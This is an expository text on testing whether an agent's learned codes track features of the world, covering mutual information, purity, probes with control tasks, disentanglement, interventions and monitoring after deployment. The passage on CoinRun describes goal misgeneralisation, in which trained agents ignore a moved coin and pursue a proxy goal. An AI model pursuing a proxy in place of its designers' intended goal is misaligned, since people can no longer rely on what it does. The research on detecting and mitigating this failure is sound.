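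Functional content depends on the payoffs, so a signal can group states in unexpected ways. Suppose the charger can also be behind the robot, all three positions are equally likely, and there are still only two lights and two turns. Furniture makes it easier to reach a charger behind the robot by turning left, so a left turn then has a payoff of 0.7 and a right turn 0.3. The best system uses one light for "left or behind" and the other for "right", and has an average payoff of 0.9. If moving the furniture swaps the 0.7 and 0.3 payoffs, the best system groups "behind" with "right" instead. In simulations of this type of game, Skyrms found that learners arrived at the best grouping in each case. Barrett concludes that the categories of such a language would be useful but arbitrary, and would not show how the world is naturally divided.

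Even in the two-state game, the red light could mean "the charger is on the right" or "turn right", and success is consistent with both because each state has exactly one suitable act. Capone's messages could likewise describe a rule or instruct the executor, and the swap test is consistent with both. The messages also don't seem to describe a rule one operation at a time. A message for a pair of operations contained the usual message for one of them in only 4% of cases under reward training and 2% under gradient training, against about 1% by chance. For the ARC rules, the reward-trained code grouped rules in ways that had little relation to how people describe the same rules in English, perhaps because only the executor's success shaped the code.

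## Measuring whether a code tracks a feature of the world

Two robots can coordinate perfectly with signals whose meaning nobody has identified. To find out what a code goes with, an experimenter has to compare it with a record of the world that doesn't come from the agent:

1. Name the feature and the environments. "The charger is in view" needs a rule for frames that show only half of the bar.
2. Label the frames from a source the agent did not use, such as a map of the room or a person watching. If the encoder learned from the same labels, a good result may show only that it memorised them.
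3. Freeze the encoder and record its codes in situations with and without the feature.
4. Choose the measure, and decide whether to apply it to single bits, whole codes or sequences, before seeing any results.
5. Fit any table or probe on some recordings and score it on others. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the held-out part should consist of whole runs or whole rooms.
6. Repeat the measurement with controls, such as shuffled labels, an untrained encoder or raw pixels in place of the codes.

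### Code 7 and the charger

Suppose the small robot uses a learned encoder with 16 codes in arbitrary order, so that 7 no longer stands for 0111. An experimenter labels 100 frames:

| | Charger in view | No charger |
|---|---|---|
| Code 7 | 45 | 5 |
| Any other code | 5 | 45 |

Half of the frames show the charger, so the uncertainty H(F) is 1 bit. Once the experimenter knows whether the code is 7, they can guess whether the frame shows the charger and be right 90% of the time. The conditional entropy is 0.9 log₂ (1/0.9) + 0.1 log₂ (1/0.1) = 0.469 bits, and the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

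This calculation treats the other 15 codes as one, so it may miss information that distinguishing them would provide. If all five charger frames without code 7 had code 3, and no other frame had code 3, the code would leave uncertainty about the charger only in the 50 frames with code 7. The conditional entropy would fall to 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.234 bits, and the mutual information would rise to 0.766 bits.

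The next step is to test the table in a room that was not used to make it. Suppose code 7 occurs in 40 of 50 frames with the charger and 10 of 50 without. The code carries 0.278 bits in this room, but an observer who still relies on the old probabilities of 90% and 10% gains less. The observer's average surprise is 0.8 log₂ (1/0.9) + 0.2 log₂ (1/0.1) = 0.786 bits, which is 0.214 bits better than guessing. In a room where code 7 was unrelated to the charger, using the old table would be worse than guessing.

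### How purity misleads

Purity is a simpler measure. For each code c, the experimenter counts the frames that have its most common feature value f, then adds up the counts and divides by the number of frames N:

purity = (1/N) Σ max n(c, f),

where n(c, f) is the number of frames with code c and value f, the maximum is over f and the sum is over c. For code 7 against all others, this gives (45 + 45)/100 = 0.9. Two useless codes do better:

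| Code | Frames with the charger | Purity | Mutual information in these frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or not 7 | 50 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.531 bits |
| The same code for every frame | 5 of 100 | 0.95 | 0 bits |
| A different code for every frame | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 1 bit |

The constant code scores well because one class is common: always guessing "no charger" is right 95% of the time. Mutual information corrects for this. It doesn't correct for having many codes, and the last row gets a perfect score on both measures although its codes are useless for new frames. Milder versions of the problem are easy to miss. If 16 codes occur at random in 100 frames, purity is about 0.66 instead of 0.5. The estimated mutual information is about

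(K − 1)(M − 1)/(2N ln 2) = 15/139 ≈ 0.11 bits,

where K is the number of codes, M the number of feature values and N the number of independent frames.

Testing on held-out data removes this illusion. When Capone assigned random messages to 239 kinds of rule, the mutual information within the sample reached its maximum, but a decoder identified only 0.3% of the rules in new episodes, which is about chance. Capone uses "purity" in the opposite direction, for the share of a rule's episodes that get its most common message, so a speaker that always sent the same message would have a purity of 1.

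When a feature is rare, it helps to divide the mutual information by H(F). If the charger is in view in 5% of frames, H(F) is only 0.286 bits, so a code that carries 0.2 bits removes 70% of the uncertainty.

### Bits, strings and sequences

Suppose two bits of a learned code take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, and the charger is in view exactly when the bits differ. Whichever value either bit takes, the charger is in view half of the time. Each bit alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about whether the charger is in view, while the pair carries 1 bit. An experimenter who tested the bits one at a time would wrongly conclude that the code does not track the charger.

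Sometimes even the whole code is too small a unit to measure. The charger's bar and the sunlit door frame can both produce 0100, and only the preceding code distinguishes them. But measuring longer sequences takes much more data. Sixteen codes form 256 pairs, and with 1,000 frames, pairs unrelated to the charger would appear to carry about 0.18 bits of information about it, compared with 0.01 bits for single codes.

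Researchers call a representation disentangled if each bit stands for one feature. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, without further assumptions, an encoder is not guaranteed to learn such a representation from images alone, although many researchers have hoped it could.

Suppose a light is on half the time and a charger is in view half the time, independently of each other, and two encoders each turn an image into two bits. One uses its first bit for the light and its second for the charger. The other also uses its first bit for the light, and sets its second to 1 when the light is on or the charger is in view, but not both. Both encoders produce all four strings equally often, and a decoder could rebuild the same images from either. Of the 24 ways to assign the four strings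 to the four situations, only 8 give each feature its own bit.

The theorem itself covers continuous variables. If two or more independent factors z produce the data, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although every entry of f(z) depends on every factor. For two Gaussian factors with the same variance, a 45° rotation has this property:

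f(z) = ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2).

Both sets of factors produce the same images with the same probabilities, so a method trained only on the images can't determine which set produced them. If its variables match one set, they mix together the factors in the other. No information is lost, though, because f is one-to-one.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how disentangled the results were. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models.

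The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that favours the right factors. The designer then has to build in an assumption that fits this structure, or supply some supervision, such as a few labels or pairs of frames known to differ in only one respect. Locatello and colleagues also suggest letting the agent interact with its surroundings, or using the order of events in time. In the example with the light and the charger, suppose the two features change rarely and independently. The first encoder's bits then change independently too, but both of the second encoder's bits flip whenever the light changes. A designer who assumes that real features change independently can therefore choose the first encoder.

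### What a probe adds

A table of frequencies is enough for 16 codes. For long strings or continuous vectors, experimenters usually train a probe, a model that predicts the feature from the code. If a charger is in view exactly when two bits differ, a neural network with a hidden layer can predict whether it is in view, but a linear probe can't, because it only takes a weighted sum of the entries.

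The stronger the probe, the harder it is to interpret its success. A large network trained on the robot's 64 raw pixels could learn a filter like (−1, 2, −1) and find the charger nearly every time, even though no encoder has picked out the charger. High accuracy would only confirm that the information is present in the pixels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, a language model, gives that word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in all sentences. Knowing grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy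 on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One large hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One small hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network gains a tenth of a point of accuracy on the real task, but it can memorise almost any labels, so its accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, barely reduced this memorisation. For the robot, an experimenter could give each spot in the room a random label and check how well the probe learns these labels.

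Later work found problems with the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags make the task unnatural. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that prompts the language model itself instead of adding a classifier. This probe seemed the most faithful in other tests but the least selective, with 74.5% accuracy on random tags. Part of that accuracy may come from the representation, if it makes each word easy to recognise, but selectivity attributes all of it to the probe.

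*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The total includes the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that needs a complicated rule or many examples scores worse even if it ends up just as accurate, so there is less need to tune its size by hand.

Control tasks remain in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probes. Newer versions fit the control to the specific shortcut that the experimenter suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning lead it to the right answer. Early states do so more often than late ones, so a probe could score well using only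 a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by about 0.27 on average on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the robot's charger were more often in view in bright rooms, the matching control would shuffle the charger labels within each level of brightness.

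### Encoders that nobody trained

Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo whose context layers had random weights. The linear probe still identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random version and 31.4 for the trained layer. Much of what a probe finds may therefore come from the input, which even a random network passes on.

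The same issue affects methods that look for structure without labels. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each internal vector of a network with a few of them, somewhat like a codebook with several active entries. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, fitted such dictionaries to trained language models and to copies with random weights. They had a language model write an explanation of each entry, then scored how well the explanation predicted when the entry was active. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, but most entries in the random networks responded to one or a few particular words at every depth, while entries in the trained network became less tied to single words in later layers.

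Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. Dictionaries whose entries were kept at or near random directions, or were activated by random rules, scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, one widely used design reproduced about two thirds of the variation but recovered only three of the features. A different design recovered nearly all of them in the same test. A measure can also pass an untrained control. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many of a layer's inputs affect each of its outputs when both are written in dictionary entries. These connections were always sparser in trained networks than in random ones.

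### Eight codes for V-JEPA 2

Liu's eight-entry codebook for V-JEPA 2 shows why these controls matter. The encoder turned each short video into 1,568 vectors, and its weights stayed fixed. A small quantiser learned to give every vector one of eight codes, without labels, from 48 videos of five activities. The most common code in a video then represented the whole video. Liu compared pairs of activities, with about ten videos each:

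| Activities | Codes of the videos | p-value | Reported mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | archery all code 5; bowling 90% code 5, 10% code 4 | 0.00012 | 0.036 bits |
| High jump and kite flying | high jump all code 5; kite flying 90% code 5, 10% code 4 | 0.00012 | 0.036 bits |
| Archery and marching | archery all code 5; marching 70% code 5, 20% code 4, 10% code 3 | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.117 bits |

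A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the codes were unrelated to the activities. It depends on the number of samples as well as the strength of the association. Suppose the robot's code 7 occurs in 52% of frames with the charger and 48% without, so that it provides about 0.001 bits of information about whether the charger is present. With 100 independent frames, p is 0.69. With 10,000, p is 0.00006, although the code is still almost useless for finding the charger.

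Two equally common activities have an entropy of 1 bit, so no code can carry more than 1 bit of information about them. Liu instead compares the mutual information with 3 bits, the most that eight codes can carry, and concludes that the codes reach 1.2 to 3.9% of the maximum. The reported amounts also appear to be in natural-logarithm units rather than bits. The percentages in the table give mutual information of 0.052 and 0.169 bits, or 5% and 17% of the 1-bit maximum, so the association is weak under either calculation.

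A bigger problem with the p-values is that the tests treated patches of the same video as independent samples, which they aren't, as Liu acknowledges in a list of caveats. A standard test gives the reported 0.00012 if each of 20 videos counts 16 times, perhaps once for each of its 16 frames. If each video counts once, the only difference between archery and bowling is that one bowling video has code 4. The mutual information would be the same 0.052 bits if that one video were archery instead, so an exact test gives p = 1. For archery and marching, it gives p = 0.21. None of the three differences is significant when each video counts once.

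As a control, Liu fed random noise through the system and found almost no mutual information. This shows how the codebook handles noise, but not how often 20 real videos, divided at random into two groups, would differ as much as the archery and bowling videos did. Shuffling the activity labels among the videos would show that, but Liu leaves it to future work. The study also reports no test on held-out videos and no comparison with an untrained encoder or with codes made from raw pixels.

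Liu nevertheless claims that any structure in the codes belongs entirely to what V-JEPA 2 learned, because the encoder could not adapt and the quantiser had no labels. Part of this is right. By the data-processing inequality,

I(activity; code) ≤ I(activity; vectors) ≤ I(activity; pixels),

so the quantiser can't add real information about the activity. But the second half of the inequality applies to the encoder too. Archery in these videos takes place outdoors and bowling indoors, and an untrained network would probably pass on some of that difference. Only a comparison with such a network could show what V-JEPA 2's training contributed.

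The result also depends on the quantiser, which Liu concedes may impose boundaries on vectors that vary smoothly. In an earlier version, which averaged the vectors at each time step, the comparison of archery and bowling was not significant (p = 0.357). Averaging may well have erased real local detail, but trying a second design after the first fails also makes a positive result by chance more likely.

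Probes trained with labels on V-JEPA 2's vectors recognise 77.3% of the actions in a standard test. The weak association is therefore more likely to result from summarising each whole video with one of eight codes than from a failure of V-JEPA 2 to represent actions.

### Features that always occur together

Even a strong, well-controlled association may be with the wrong feature. Liu chose archery and bowling to contrast two ways of gripping an object, but the activities also differ in scenery and colour. Liu acknowledges that a code that separated them perfectly could be tracking the grip, the scenery or the colours.

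If two features F and G have the same value in every recorded frame, then I(F;C) = I(G;C) for every code C, and purity, held-out accuracy and selectivity are also exactly the same for both features. These measures therefore can't show whether a code tracks the robot's charger or a wall socket that is always beside it, and neither can reward or prediction.

When a socket and a charger usually appear together, a few exceptions help a great deal in working out which one a code tracks. If the recordings include ten frames with a socket and no charger, and code 7 occurs in nine of them, it probably tracks the socket. If the recordings contain no such frames, someone has to create them.

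## Testing codes by intervention and under new conditions

An association between a code and a feature is known to hold only in the environments where it was measured. Stuart Armstrong includes this limit in his criterion in *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018). Under his criterion, a variable X inside an agent is a symbol for a variable x in the world, in a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X lets one predict x well within E. Tracking, as defined for the small robot's codes, is the same relation, and mutual information is one way to measure it.

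Armstrong's first example is a neural network trained to distinguish black cats from white dogs. Its output predicts "cat" and "black" equally well in the training images, so in those images it is a symbol for both rather than for either one alone. To separate the two meanings, someone has to show the network a white cat or a black dog.

His second example is a thermostat, whose internal variable depends on the current in a wire from a thermometer. In a laboratory, the variable follows the temperature almost perfectly. Elsewhere, the sun may shine on the thermometer or someone may replace the wire, and the variable then still follows the current but no longer the temperature. Armstrong therefore concludes that the variable is better described as measuring current. A person who wanted the right temperature could move the thermometer into the shade.

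In a 2019 follow-up, *syntax vs semantics alarm better example than thermostat*, Armstrong compares ways to detect an intruder in a greenhouse. A door alarm fails if the burglar climbs through a window, and it goes off falsely if the wind blows the door open. A heat camera works in more situations, and a human guard in more still. But a method that works in more situations can still fail where another works. If a burglar paints over the camera's lens and then uses the door, the alarm works but the camera doesn't. Armstrong adds that no computable agent could track the intruder in every conceivable environment.

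A commenter on the 2018 post objected that the criterion assumes what a solution to the grounding problem should explain. People use cups before they learn the word "cup", so meaning seems to begin before there is a variable to test. Another commenter complained that Armstrong had also assumed that the world is already divided into features.

In 2019, Armstrong acknowledged that almost any internal variable matches some feature if people can define features however they like. For example, someone could list every state of a nearby waterfall that coincided with code 7 and call the list a feature. He therefore required features to be reasonably simple and to make sense without reference to the code. He also required people to choose the internal variable for some reason other than its correlation with the feature, such as its being a named variable in a program. These requirements rule out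 the waterfall feature but don't explain how meaning begins. That omission matters little to an engineer testing a robot, because the program already lists the codes and the engineer knows which feature is important.

### Chargers on a dark floor

The small robot's learned encoder produced code 7 in 45 of 50 frames with the charger and 5 of 50 without. Suppose every charger in those recordings stood on dark floor, and all the frames without a charger showed light floor. An experimenter then photographs the two missing combinations, each in 20 different places:

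| | Dark floor | Light floor |
|---|---|---|
| Charger bar | code 7 in 45 of 50 (old) | code 7 in 2 of 20 (new) |
| No bar | code 7 in 18 of 20 (new) | code 7 in 5 of 50 (old) |

Code 7 occurs 90% of the time on a dark floor and 10% of the time on a light floor, with or without a bar, so it tracks the floor. If all four combinations of floor and bar were equally common, the code would carry 0.531 bits about the floor and none about the charger.

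Twenty photographs of each kind are enough here. If code 7 were equally likely in both new sets, a split as uneven as 2 and 18 would occur by chance less than one time in a million, assuming the photographs are independent.

"Floor" may still be the wrong name for the feature. A dark floor makes the lower half of the image darker, and a shadow on a light floor might have the same effect. The experimenter would have to photograph shadows on a light floor and check whether the feature responds to them too.

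### Three kinds of intervention

An experimenter can change the world, as in the photographs, but can also change the code directly or turn it back into a picture.

| Intervention | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the feature and watch the code | The feature affects the code | Whether the agent uses the code |
| Change the code and watch the behaviour | The code affects what the agent does | What the code tracks in the world |
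| Decode the code and look at the picture | What the decoder can rebuild from the code | Which details the decoder filled in |

A code can record a feature that the agent never uses. If the fifth bit of the robot's code records room brightness, covering the window changes that bit. But flipping the bit does not affect the robot's behaviour when its rules ignore it.

Suppose the robot faces a blank wall on light floor and the experimenter replaces its code with 7. If the robot then drives forward, this shows that code 7 makes it do so, but the result would be the same whether the code tracked chargers, dark floor or nothing at all. Capone's message swaps, which ruined the executor's output, also tested how messages were used.

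Decoding is the easiest of the three to misread. A decoder trained on the original recordings would probably turn code 7 into a picture of a bar on a dark floor, because most images with that code contained both. That picture could be mistaken for evidence that the code represents the charger. A better test is to encode a photograph of an empty dark floor and decode the result. If a bar appears, it came from the decoder's training.

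### When the coin moves

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

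This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities under new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. The CoinRun agents have no discrete codes, but the same reasoning applies to them as to the case of the charger and the floor.

Moving the coin ruled out "go to the coin" but left both "go right" and "go to the wall" possible. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so its policy seems to have learned "go right". They also examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates the value of each situation during training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The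 policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

In another test, the agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and went to the gem 89% of the time. As with Armstrong's black cats, nothing in training determined whether colour or shape was the right feature.

A success rate alone can hide such failures. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. But a program that chose randomly among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, since most coins lay on the way.

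Armstrong and colleagues also tested their own method, which collects images from 50 of the new levels without any rewards and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the training data. A person then picks the right function by looking at one example image for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both functions, without the person's choice, got it in 65.42%. These results need independent confirmation because the researchers worked with the company Aligned AI, the algorithm is proprietary, and they tested it on one game.

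### How many exceptions training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Mazes were harder, as agents kept relying on location until the reward could appear anywhere within a quite large region in one corner.

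*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few exceptions may not be enough. Suppose 1% of the robot's training rooms have the charger on light floor. A robot that always heads for dark floor earns 0 in these rooms and 1 in all the others, so its average return is only 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may well produce this robot.

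They recommend training against the worst case. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

the difference between the best possible return in that level and the return the policy gets. A program that looks for levels with high regret would choose the light-floor rooms, where the robot's regret is 1, and would keep choosing them until the robot learned to look for the bar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of optimal for any mix of levels. In their grid worlds, existing methods of this kind learned the wrong goal less often than standard training, though they didn't always avoid it. The proof assumes that the designer can train in the exceptional levels and that the reward is correct there. If no available room has a charger on light floor, the method has nothing to find.

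### Robot arms that repeat their training

The same problem appears in vision-language-action models, large neural networks that receive camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested several models that succeeded in more than 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. When it moved the objects in one group of tasks, OpenVLA and Pi0 had a success rate of 0%, and Pi0.5 had a success rate of 38%.

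The models coped better with altered objects and reworded instructions, but *RageVLA* (2026) points out that these changes leave the layout and the task unchanged. A model can therefore pass by replaying movements it learned in training, much as a CoinRun agent can pick up coins by running right. To prevent this, the paper randomises the position and orientation of every object during training, so that a model can no longer infer an object's location from its identity.

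*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests seven kinds of change and shows that models sometimes misjudge the target's position after the camera moves. Newer results are better but uneven. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists an overall score of 84.6% for Pi0.5 on this test, while its own model's score fell by 21.3 points to 67.3% when the layout changed. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success when the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose, close to its 98.2% under the original conditions, but its method alone doesn't solve viewpoint changes or large rearrangements.

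Pi0.5's scores of 38% and 84.6% come from different tests and perhaps from differently trained copies of the model. Even so, the gap suggests that a single robustness score means little without a list of the changes it covers.

### Switching codes inside a network

Moving a coin shows what an agent's behaviour depends on, but not where in the network the relevant information is. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted a codebook into each layer of language models so that they could switch codes directly. At each layer, the network replaces its activation vector with the sum of the k code vectors closest to it in angle. Further training lets the network adapt to this restriction.

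In the clearest test, the network had to predict sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which leads at random to one of ten others. With k = 1, particular codes became active for particular states. When a code was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average. For the best single neuron, set to detect the same share of the state's occurrences, the figure was 70.5%.

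These figures show only an association. In 500 random transitions, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes with those for another state, and the network's predictions moved almost entirely to the states that could follow the new one. Changing the codes in a single layer had a much smaller effect, because several layers hold the information. Testing only one layer at a time might therefore have led them to conclude that the codes hardly mattered.

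The network in this test had clear codes but produced valid transitions only 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% for the original. With 128 active codes per layer, the figure was 95.82%, but a state is then harder to read from any one code.

Switching codes also changed the output of a model trained on Wikipedia articles. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active throughout texts on a given topic, then forced them to be active at every word. The share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. When they replaced only one of the eight active codes in each affected codebook, it rose to 47.5%. This shows that the codes can make the model write about football, but not that it depends on them when it normally does so. Testing that would require removing the codes and checking whether the model stopped writing about football. Tamkin and colleagues did not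 test networks that process images.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic made a similar swap in a much larger language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using continuous features instead of codes. The model normally output Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced its internal features for Texas with those for California, the output changed to Sacramento.

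### Images that a network can't tell apart

Metamers are different inputs that a system treats as the same. The small robot has 2⁵¹² possible frames and 16 codes, so an average code covers 2⁵⁰⁸ frames, nearly all of which look like random noise. Comparing frames that share a code shows what the code ignores, without needing a trained decoder that might add details the code doesn't contain.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created metamers for networks trained to recognise objects:

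1. They fed a photograph to the network and recorded the activations at one stage.
2. They started a second image from random noise and computed how changing each pixel would affect the difference between its activations and the recorded ones.
3. They adjusted the pixels repeatedly to reduce this difference, while the network's weights stayed fixed.
4. They accepted the result only if the activations matched far better than those of two random photographs and the network put both images in the same class.

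People then saw the metamers and chose among 16 categories. For all ten networks in the main experiments, the later the stage a metamer came from, the less often people recognised it. At the latest stages, they did little better than chance (6.25%). Many of these images looked like noise to people, although the networks still classified them like the original photographs. Metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard to recognise. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them less often than the networks did.

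The metamers that people found hard to recognise also tended to be hard for other networks. Each network therefore seems to treat some different images as the same in its own way, beyond what the task requires. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, since matching the activations of several networks at once made the metamers more recognisable. However, the metamers produced from groups of adversarially trained vision transformers looked natural but were still hard to recognise. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the test to networks that process graphs, and *MAME* uses people's perceptual responses to guide the search for metamers.

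A robot that never encounters such noise may work well. The metamers show that a network's output for "bird" can reliably indicate birds in ordinary photographs without doing so across all possible images.

### Monitoring after deployment

Tests before deployment cover only the conditions that someone thought of. Afterwards, the simplest thing to monitor is how often each code occurs. Suppose code 7 made up 10% of frames during testing and makes up 25% this week. The KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies is then at least

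0.25 log₂ (0.25/0.10) + 0.75 log₂ (0.75/0.90) ≈ 0.13 bits.

With 16 codes and 1,000 independent frames, chance alone would give about 0.01 bits, so something has changed. The cause could be more dark floor, a dirty lens or a robot that spends more time in one room.

A code can stop tracking the same thing even if its frequency doesn't change. If the staff move every charger from dark floor to light floor, code 7 occurs as often as before, because the bar never affected it, but the chargers are now somewhere else. The robot's docking record would reveal this, since driving forward on code 7 would no longer end at a charger. A world model can provide another check, which needs no labels, because the average surprisal of the next code under the model rises when codes start to follow each other in new ways.

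#### Unfamiliar inputs

An encoder that picks the nearest prototype returns a code for any input, even an unfamiliar one. Suppose a striped poster gives strip outputs of (60, 60, 60, 60), and the nearest prototype is (0, 40, 40, 0), which the robot has learned to treat as a charger straight ahead. The robot then drives into the poster. It could avoid this by checking the distance to the prototype, which is 89. If 99% of familiar frames lie within 10 of their nearest prototype, the robot can flag the poster as unfamiliar. The vigilance test in adaptive resonance theory makes this kind of check as part of choosing a category.

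This check can't catch a lamp that looks exactly like the charger's bar, because its distance to the charger prototype is just as small.

After flagging an input, the robot could stop or ask for help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention research from 2024 on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and can ask an expert for the best action, but incur a penalty for asking. If the penalty is 0.1 for each question and 1 for each wrong movement, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong movement is above 10%, provided the expert is always right.

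#### Codes that change as the encoder learns

If the encoder keeps learning, code 7 may come to cover different images while the policy table keeps its old row. To detect this, an engineer can store a fixed set of labelled images and encode them again after each update. Suppose 20 of them show a charger straight ahead and had code 7 before the update:

| After the update | What has happened | Repair |
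|---|---|---|
| All 20 have code 12, which was unused before | The code has a new name | Move the policy row from 7 to 12 |
| 10 have code 7 and 10 have code 12 | The category has split | Copy the row for 7 to 12 |
| All 20 still have code 7, but so do 30 images of blank walls | Two categories have merged | Undo the update or retrain the encoder |

Looking only at the charger images would miss the merger in the last row, so the set needs images of everything the robot has to tell apart. Freezing the encoder prevents all three changes but also stops it from adapting. The stored images also go out of date. If the building gets a new floor, the engineer has to add photographs of it, because the old ones can't show which codes the new floor produces.
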